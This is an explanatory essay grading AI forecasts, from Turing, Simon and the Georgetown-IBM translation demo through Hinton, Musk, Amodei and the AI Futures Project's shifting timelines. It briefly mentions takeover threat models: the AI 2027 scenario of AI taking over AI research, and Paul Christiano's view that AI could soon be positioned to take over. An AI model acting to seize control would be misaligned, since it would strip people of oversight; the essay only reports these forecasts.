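| Turing test, five-minute version | Yes, since 2025 | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than the actual person |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: can attempt almost any information task | Yes, since 2023 | Chatbots' breadth |
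| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as people | In ARC-AGI-3's games, but not shown elsewhere | Fewer actions than people on 96% of levels |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI: matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Arguable | Depends on which tasks count, and how many make up "most" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Probably not | Weak long-term memory |
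| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No | No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No | Two at most look close to done |

The verdict on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is the least certain of the three negative verdicts. Models still depend on a harness to save notes for them, and Hendrycks and colleagues think such aids hide the models' weak memory without fixing it. But notes could count as memory under Burnell and colleagues' approach, which tests the whole system. In that case, a better harness could change the verdict to yes without any change to the model.

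## What did AI researchers predict before deep learning, and what happened?

The declarations of September 2026 had a precedent in November 1957, when Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, also made four predictions with a ten-year deadline, which makes them easy to check.

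The table lists the best-known predictions from AI's first two decades. All predate deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which became the field's main approach after 2012.

| Year | Source | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing | After five minutes, an average judge will pick out the machine at most 70% of the time | About 2000 | Came true late, by 2025 |
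| 1954 | Léon Dostert | Computers will translate "important functional areas of several languages" | 1957–1959 | Came true late, and at first only in narrow areas |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Came true 30 years late |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Came true 29 to 59 years late, depending on what counts as important |
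| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Vague, arguably came true late |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Failed, though partly true later |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Failed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Failed |
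| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Mid-1990s | Vague, but failed on any reading |
| 1970 | *Life* magazine, quoting Minsky | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | Failed, but Minsky denied saying it |

None of the ten predictions clearly met its deadline. Most of those about a single skill came true decades late, while those about general ability were still unfulfilled at the end of the century.

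Turing's prediction required a machine to fool the judge only 30% of the time, a more modest threshold than people tend to remember. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an American Heritage article from about 2000 that the magazine's website dates to 2024, gives his wording. GPT-4.5 met the 30% threshold in 2025, even without being given a persona.

### The translation machine

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Dostert, who headed Georgetown's language institute, predicted that electronic translation in important areas "may well be an accomplished fact" in five years, or perhaps three. IBM expected to have a purpose-built translating machine in three to five years, as Plumb (1954)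 reported in The New York Times.

According to Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, the program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings. The stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". Under one rule, the computer checked a code on the ending and printed "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*. Other rules swapped neighbouring words or left one out. The rules used only adjacent items, and the program had no categories for nouns or verbs. The sixty or so test sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

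The translations read well because the designers had restricted the task tightly. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns. But the sentences that most impressed the reporters were on general subjects, and the linguist Paul Garvin had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for them. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months before abandoning it.

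One newspaper reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the vocabulary with about 17 times the rules, so whoever supplied the figure expected to need fewer rules per word as the vocabulary grew. In fact, larger vocabularies brought more ambiguity.

The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which funded this research, eventually asked a committee called ALPAC to review it. In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was "in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, the Georgetown project had needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than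 readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. ALPAC also printed samples from four systems, with errors such as "maritime piglets" for guinea pigs and "cages of different fabrics" for cells of different tissues in a Russian article on space biology.

ALPAC argued, partly on economic grounds, that the government had little need for machine translation. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, still recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics. The committee also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that automatic translation would come one day, but only when machines could "understand" the text.

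ALPAC was less fair when it pointed out that the 1954 translations were more readable than the later ones. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program was a demonstration written for a particular set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate real articles.

The ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996). A few projects survived, and Nelson (1967) lists the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the institutions still involved a year later. Canada began translating weather forecasts by computer in 1977, which arguably fulfils Dostert's hedged prediction about two decades late. Computers did not translate general text well until the neural networks of the 2010s.

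### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon and Newell acknowledged that they had little evidence for their predictions. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their warning that successful examples were "still very few". One program could tell an A from an O, another played checkers fairly well, and their own found proofs in logic. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining those words. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they say the same of humans, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

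The chess prediction had the clearest outcome. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. According to Communications of the ACM, John McCarthy, who had named the field, was rather dismissive of the achievement. Simon and Newell had correctly predicted that a computer would win, but they had hoped to do it with programs that solved problems as people do. Deep Blue relied much more on the speed of its search.

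In 1996, a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Some mathematicians would not call that theorem important, but the results of autumn 2026 are undoubtedly important.

The prediction about music was vague because it did not specify which critics had to approve or how many. Simon and Newell already had a candidate in 1957, a piece by the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois that a "competent judge" had found aesthetically interesting. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but the prediction was about critics.

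The psychology prediction was looser, since it also counted theories that were "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Even so, psychologists were slow to take up the idea. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that the computer at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies ran for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the center had not used it to simulate thinking. The view of the mind as a kind of computer spread only when psychologists got personal computers in the late 1970s. Describing thinking as information processing is now common, but most theories in psychology are still not programs.

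In the emails of Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon calls the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and says he would make them again. He has a point about the direction of progress, but all four dates were wrong. Anyone deciding what to fund in 1957 would have needed to know whether to expect a computer chess champion in ten years or forty.

### General intelligence within a generation

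I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. That put its arrival between 1972 and 1989. He expected people to use such a machine to design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress, which in 1962 he dated to 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, 16 years later than his 1962 date.

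*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced many of these forecasts to their original sources and concluded that people often exaggerate the hype of the period. One example is Simon's remark about "any work that a man can do". Simon made it in 1960, not 1965 as writers often say, so its 20-year deadline was 1980. In the same passage, he expected people to keep jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face service, because they would have a comparative advantage there. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

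This defence is weaker than it looks, because people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast. It still makes sense for the machine to do the accounts and the person to dig. Simon's economics is therefore compatible with the plain reading of his sentence, that machines would be able to do any job by 1980, and that prediction was wrong.

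Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. He did not specify which ones might remain or how long a generation was, but the prediction was wrong on any reasonable reading. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling AI one of the hardest problems in science.

The boldest prediction may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied it at once, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said Darrach had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, but there are good reasons to believe Minsky. Three years earlier, he had given a timeline of a whole generation. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described Shakey, a robot that could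 barely get down a straight corridor, as fit to explore the moon by itself for months. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to opinion in the field. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The last group, who expected it to take until after 2022, were right.

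### Why the early methods stalled

Many early programs worked by search, trying out sequences of steps until one led to the goal. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. By Papert's figures, a player has about 7 legal moves in a typical checkers position and about 30 in chess. Looking $n$ moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering $7^n$ or $30^n$ sequences. For six moves, that is about 118,000 in checkers and 729 million in chess. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead in chess, where two more moves mean 900 times as many sequences.

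Programmers can reduce the search with rules of thumb for discarding bad moves, but they need to know which moves are bad. That is hard in chess and much harder in everyday life, where the relevant knowledge has no obvious limits.

Until the mid-1970s, researchers mostly avoided this problem by working in "microworlds", small artificial settings with few objects and clear rules. The program SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange the blocks in its simulated world, but it had no information about anything else. Researchers hoped to make the microworlds more realistic and then join them together, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus recounted in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988).

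Understanding one part of life takes knowledge of the others. A program with a complete set of facts about restaurants still wouldn't understand why a diner ran out without paying when he heard that his house was on fire. Minsky listed cause and effect, time, purpose and place among the minimum a program would need. He had hoped that cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts would be enough. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that common sense is mostly a skill, which children learn from a huge number of particular cases. Today's language models learn from examples rather than from a catalogue, which suggests that the brothers were at least partly right.

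Toy problems hid both difficulties because they required only short searches and hardly any background knowledge. Researchers who expected success on these problems to scale up to harder ones committed the first-step fallacy.

### Lighthill and the first "AI winter"

In a review published in 1973, the British applied mathematician James Lighthill found that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. One general reason he gave was that the number of possibilities a program had to search grew exponentially with the size of the problem. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time.

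Many histories call this the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations. The historian Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that there was no such winter. In his view, some groups lost their grants, but AI as a whole kept growing through the 1970s, and the story of a general collapse arose later.

Much of what Muehlhauser collected supports Haigh. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" only in 1984. Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher and historian of the field, described roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he was a freshman in 1974. Still, the setback was real for British researchers, for machine translation and for neural networks. The histories Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had come to understand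 how hard human-level AI would be. If Haigh is right, though, the popular picture of regular booms and collapses in AI is based on fewer cases than people assume.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The next boom was in a narrower kind of program, the expert system, which stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to new cases. The first commercial success, R1, worked out which components a customer's computer order needed. By 1986 it was saving its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

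In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The plan alarmed American firms, which formed a research consortium, and the British government, which restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's review. The Japanese researchers designed machines with many processors working in parallel, programmed in formal logic. By 1992 they had spent more than $400 million and built working prototypes, along with new programming languages for them. The project advanced parallel computing, but it did not produce the promised machines that could converse, translate and reason about everyday matters. Japanese companies did not want the technology, because ordinary computers had improved so fast that there was little reason to buy a specialised one.

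Senior researchers had seen that exaggerated claims could lead to a loss of funding and interest. In 1984 Drew McDermott, moderating a panel at an AI conference, urged his colleagues to restrain their claims to prevent such an "AI Winter". One came a few years later. Expert systems proved expensive to update and unreliable in cases their developers had not foreseen, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. In 1989 the Pentagon dropped a project to build a truck that could drive itself across a battlefield.

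Muehlhauser concludes that people in the early 1980s were mainly excited about useful, narrow programs. Their excitement should therefore not be counted as another failed prediction of general intelligence. One collection of published forecasts contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on extrapolating computer power, not on enthusiasm about expert systems.

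### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made two of those three forecasts. He estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extended the trend in hardware to find when machines would match it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, later used much the same method. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea that superhuman AI would bring a "singularity", a point beyond which nobody can foresee events. Some of the dates they predicted have not arrived yet.

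| Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988): a supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | 2010 | Early, by his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec (1988): a personal computer does so | 2030 | Early, by the same estimate |
| Moravec (1988): robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Open |
| Vinge (1993): people have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, and surely between 2005 and 2030 | First date missed on most readings, range still open |
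| Kurzweil (1999): an inexpensive computer matches the brain | About 2019 | Missed, by his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil (1999): a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Short versions passed, stricter ones open |
| Kurzweil (2005): the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Moravec's hardware forecasts look excellent and Kurzweil's looks poor, mainly because Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 trillion operations a second and Kurzweil at 20,000 trillion. A graphics card costing less than $1,000 passed Moravec's figure in about 2017, but no desktop computer then had anything like human intelligence. Either his estimate was too low or the hardware was not enough without the right software and training, and probably both. Still, all three men expected growing computer power to drive progress in AI, and the success of scaling supports that view.

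The wording of Vinge's forecast makes it hard to judge. No system in 2023 had superhuman general intelligence, but someone who holds the extension view could argue that people already had the *means* to create it and only needed to scale up what they had.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The rules require judges to interview each candidate for two hours, so GPT-4.5's five-minute conversations don't settle the bet. American Heritage dismissed Kurzweil's broader forecast as resting on a dubious assumption about exponential growth in computing power. With three years left, 2029 is no longer an eccentric date for human-level AI.

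### Sceptics who were wrong

Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Two years later he lost to a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, in a game arranged by Seymour Papert. When a newsletter printed the game beside his sentence, Dreyfus protested that he had only been stating a fact about the programs of the time and had not made a prediction.

That is fair if we consider only that sentence. But Dreyfus had also written that significant progress on a class of problems that included chess would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", and Deep Blue was a digital computer. Papert noticed that Dreyfus had hardly considered how much larger and faster computers might become, which was one reason for the mistake. Muehlhauser nevertheless found Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of the 1960s largely correct, and for roughly the right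 reasons.

Papert soon made a similar mistake. In 1969 he and Minsky proved that the simplest neural networks, single-layer perceptrons, could not compute certain functions without becoming absurdly large. They added their "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to several layers would be "sterile". Many researchers considered the matter closed, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared. Every leading AI model today is a neural network with many layers. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, had made wild claims for it in 1959, including that it could have original ideas. But he had also predicted that machines based on statistics would prevail over those based on logic, which happened roughly half a century later.

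Other doubters were wrong about which abilities computers would lack. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate, because translation takes intuition. A little over twenty years before ChatGPT, the American Heritage article called a machine that could hold a true conversation an "ever-receding dream". Its writer had judged a Turing test contest in the 1990s and had always recognised the computer after a couple of questions.

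Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer than any of them. He suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple, describable job. This describes a neural network well. He was wrong only in thinking that a new machine might be needed, because today's networks run as software on digital computers.

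## How have predictions made since 2012 turned out?

The website AI Forecast Ledger tracks twelve public predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and by August 2026 it had settled five of them. Only one had come true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code within months, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

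One in five is a poor record, but the site deliberately logs "the loudest public predictions", and people get noticed by promising a lot soon. Predictions with near deadlines can also be graded sooner. A failed 2024 prediction that AI would do something by 2025 could be marked wrong as soon as 2025 ended, while a prediction that AI will never do it can go ungraded for decades.

The table below uses broader criteria. It includes public predictions made by named people since 2012 if others have graded or disputed them and events up to December 2026 count for or against them. Claims that AI would not do something also count as predictions.

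| Year | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Too early |
| 2016 | Elon Musk | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Failed |
| 2021 | Daniel Kokotajlo | A year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 | Roughly right |
| 2022 | Yann LeCun | Text will never teach a model that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong by 2023 |
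| 2022 | Gary Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong about progress, partly right about reliability |
| 2024 | Musk | AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Failed |
| 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Pretraining as we know it will end | Premature, since pretraining sped up in 2026 |
| 2025 | Sam Altman | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Disputed |
| 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | About four months late at his own company |
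| 2025 | Eric Schmidt | AI will make great progress in mathematics | Right |

### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

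Hospitals have hired more radiologists since then. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown 55% to 400 by 2025 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The average radiologist earned $571,000 that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). US government statisticians expect radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

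In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work and how many scans they need, which were outside it. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

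Hinton's advice could have been bad even if his prediction had come true on time. If software halved the time a radiologist spends on each scan but doctors then ordered twice as many scans, hospitals would need just as many radiologists. Radiologists told CNN that demand for imaging and an ageing population had probably caused the growth in their field. Some people also chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, according to The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training who knows them.

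Elon Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars failed in a similar way. Besides the cross-country drive, he expected over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. So a car could drive itself by Musk's date, in one area and from another company, but the technology was far from the scale he had predicted.

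Musk's dates for AGI have also moved. According to Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, he said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and in November 2024 that he expected AGI by 2026 and superintelligence by 2029. The 2026 deadline is a few weeks away. In July 2026 he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI (Fortune, 2026). Nobody can grade that claim because it has no deadline or test.

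### When AI started writing most of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within 12 months. The starting point was far lower. Google had said in late 2024 that AI wrote over 25% of its new code, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella put his company's share at 20–30% in April 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*.

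Amodei did not say whose code he meant, so the most generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's. Seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that it had not come true even there. In January 2026, ten months after the prediction, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 90% of the software behind new versions of Claude (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, 2026). Later that month Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool, said he hadn't written any code for over two months (Nolan, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, 2026).

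It is less clear when Amodei's prediction came true outside the AI companies. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits his remark after a year and says AI probably was generating at least 90% of all new lines of code, although the blogger had saved the remark expecting to laugh at it. This is an informed guess, not a measurement. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, since people still decide what to build and check the result.

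AI Forecast Ledger correctly counts Amodei's March 2025 prediction as a miss. But a programmer who believed him would have been better prepared than one who believed the people who mocked him. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests a correction that fits this case. When leaders of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

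Amodei's larger prediction cannot be judged yet. In October 2024 he suggested that "powerful AI", his preferred term for something close to AGI, could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic has since given early 2027 as its date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

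### Claims that AI had hit a wall

In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun gave an unusually precise example of what language models could not do. He said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought nobody bothers to write such things down. ChatGPT could answer a question about this within about a year. The example doesn't support LeCun's broader claim that models need more than text to understand the physical world, though that claim may still be right.

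Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. The title now looks wrong, since GPT-4 came out a year later, followed by the gold medals and the solutions to open problems. Marcus also argued that larger models would remain unreliable, and he was partly right, since current models still produce made-up information.

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end because developers were running out of data. He had good reason to say so, as pretraining had progressed slowly since GPT-4. But reinforcement learning kept AI as a whole improving, and progress in pretraining sped up again in 2026. Treating one stalled method as the limit of the whole field is a mistake much like the first-step fallacy in reverse.

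Sceptics' predictions fared worst in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a forecast about AI in mathematics that Marcus called "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw what it would do.

Todd also underestimated the pace of progress, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd says he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although it is about as large a step as a rise from 10%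 to 20% on the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow.

His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is well supported for the 18 months he examined. But progress sped up during those months, so almost any forecast based on the earlier trend would have looked too cautious. Someone who graded driverless-car forecasts made between 2015 and 2020 would have concluded that almost everyone was too optimistic.

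### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The best-known successful forecast of the period is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes the development of AI year by year. It came out in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT (Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026).

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* scored the essay's individual claims and found them "generally very impressive", though less accurate for later years. One claim it singles out is that in 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover the cost of training a model within about a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could take the essay for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. It also lists some errors. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips to China in mid-2024, but it did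 so in late 2022. The essay expected AI to match strong players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022. The flood of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo expected did not arrive.

Kokotajlo's dates were therefore too late on two of these points and too early on the third. The graders are not entirely independent of him, since Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later co-wrote *AI 2027* with him. But the essay and its date are public, so anyone can check its predictions against what happened. The essay's overall accuracy is also more impressive because it is detailed, and a detailed forecast is far more likely to be wrong somewhere than a vague one.

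### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's new organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a sequel. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a future in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The project has revised its dates several times since:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Kokotajlo's median date for AGI falls from about 2029 to 2027 |
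| February 2025 | His median moves back to 2028 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* appears, with 2027 as the most likely year |
| About January 2026 | The project expects AI that codes autonomously in the early 2030s, and superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | The project expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 |

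The rows do not all describe the same event. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar standard for research, measured against a team of the world's best human researchers.

Kokotajlo's forecast changed less in January 2026 than press coverage suggested. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared his new date for autonomous coding with the old date of 2027. But 2027 had been the *most likely* year, while the new date was a median, the date by which he gives AI an even chance of arriving. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027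 but the median is after 2029. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 two months before *AI 2027* appeared.

The dates did move later, though, because progress had been slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches full automation of coding about 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the rapid part of the scenario would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to 75%, which moves the start of the rapid part to about August 2027. At least one prediction was too low. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September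 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

In August the project changed its method, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had been relying on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. For example, if AI makes programmers 50% faster and that gain doubles every six months, they will work at twice their speed without AI in six months and three times in a year. The new dates were only slightly earlier, and the three felt somewhat more confident in them.

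Three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the twofold speed-up and AI's 80% share in it to calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (roughly $2^{0.8}$). Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. At that level, AI's effect on research was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although other measures were still behind the scenario.

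All the forecasters on the project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the AI researcher's arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The August model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, puts it in February 2027.

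The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on data about the same company. METR also said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. By the same calculation, AI's own contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4, and a result at the lower end would be much less dramatic. The model gave this outcome a probability of under 4%, and a rough measurement suggests it has happened, so either the model or the measurement could be wrong. The forecasters concluded that the error was mainly in their model, but they have not been able to establish its cause.

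### Chollet, Sentinel and others

François Chollet's forecasts for AGI have become earlier. In 2024 he argued that methods based on language models had reached a plateau. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to five, which implied 2030. In March 2026, when the best model scored under 1% on his new benchmark, he still predicted 2030 or the early 2030s. He shortened his forecast again after GPT-6 Astra nearly completed that benchmark in September.

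His move to earlier dates suggests that he had underestimated how soon companies would find and use something beyond scaling. It does not mean he has adopted the extension view, since he counts reasoning models as a departure from scaling.

Other forecasters revised their predictions in November 2026. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who once argued that the world would have years of warning, now thinks AI could be in a position to take over within six to twelve months.

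Mowshowitz thinks these changes are in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing how fast they were moving.

Many of these forecasters were responding to METR's report, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to four or five. Their revisions are still useful for judging them, because a good forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier. Anyone who expects to move their date earlier next year should already have done so. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions, which is to its credit. But its expected date for AI that can do programmers' work moved by years within a few months, so plans based on such a forecast should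 allow for a wide range of dates.

### Do predictions about jobs and daily life fail more often?

Predictions about what AI can do have failed in both directions. Musk expected too much by 2025, Amodei was a few months early, and LeCun, Marcus and Todd expected too little. Failed predictions about jobs and daily life have mostly overestimated change. Radiologists kept their jobs, a million robotaxis did not appear in 2020, and AI propaganda was a smaller problem than Kokotajlo had feared. People who expected little change have been more accurate. Todd said in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and by late 2026 AI had not had large effects on employment or economic output.

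Altman's prediction is harder to judge. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. The prediction did fail if it was about the economy as a whole. But an agent had taken over all of Cherny's programming by late November 2025, so it had arguably joined at least one company's workforce.

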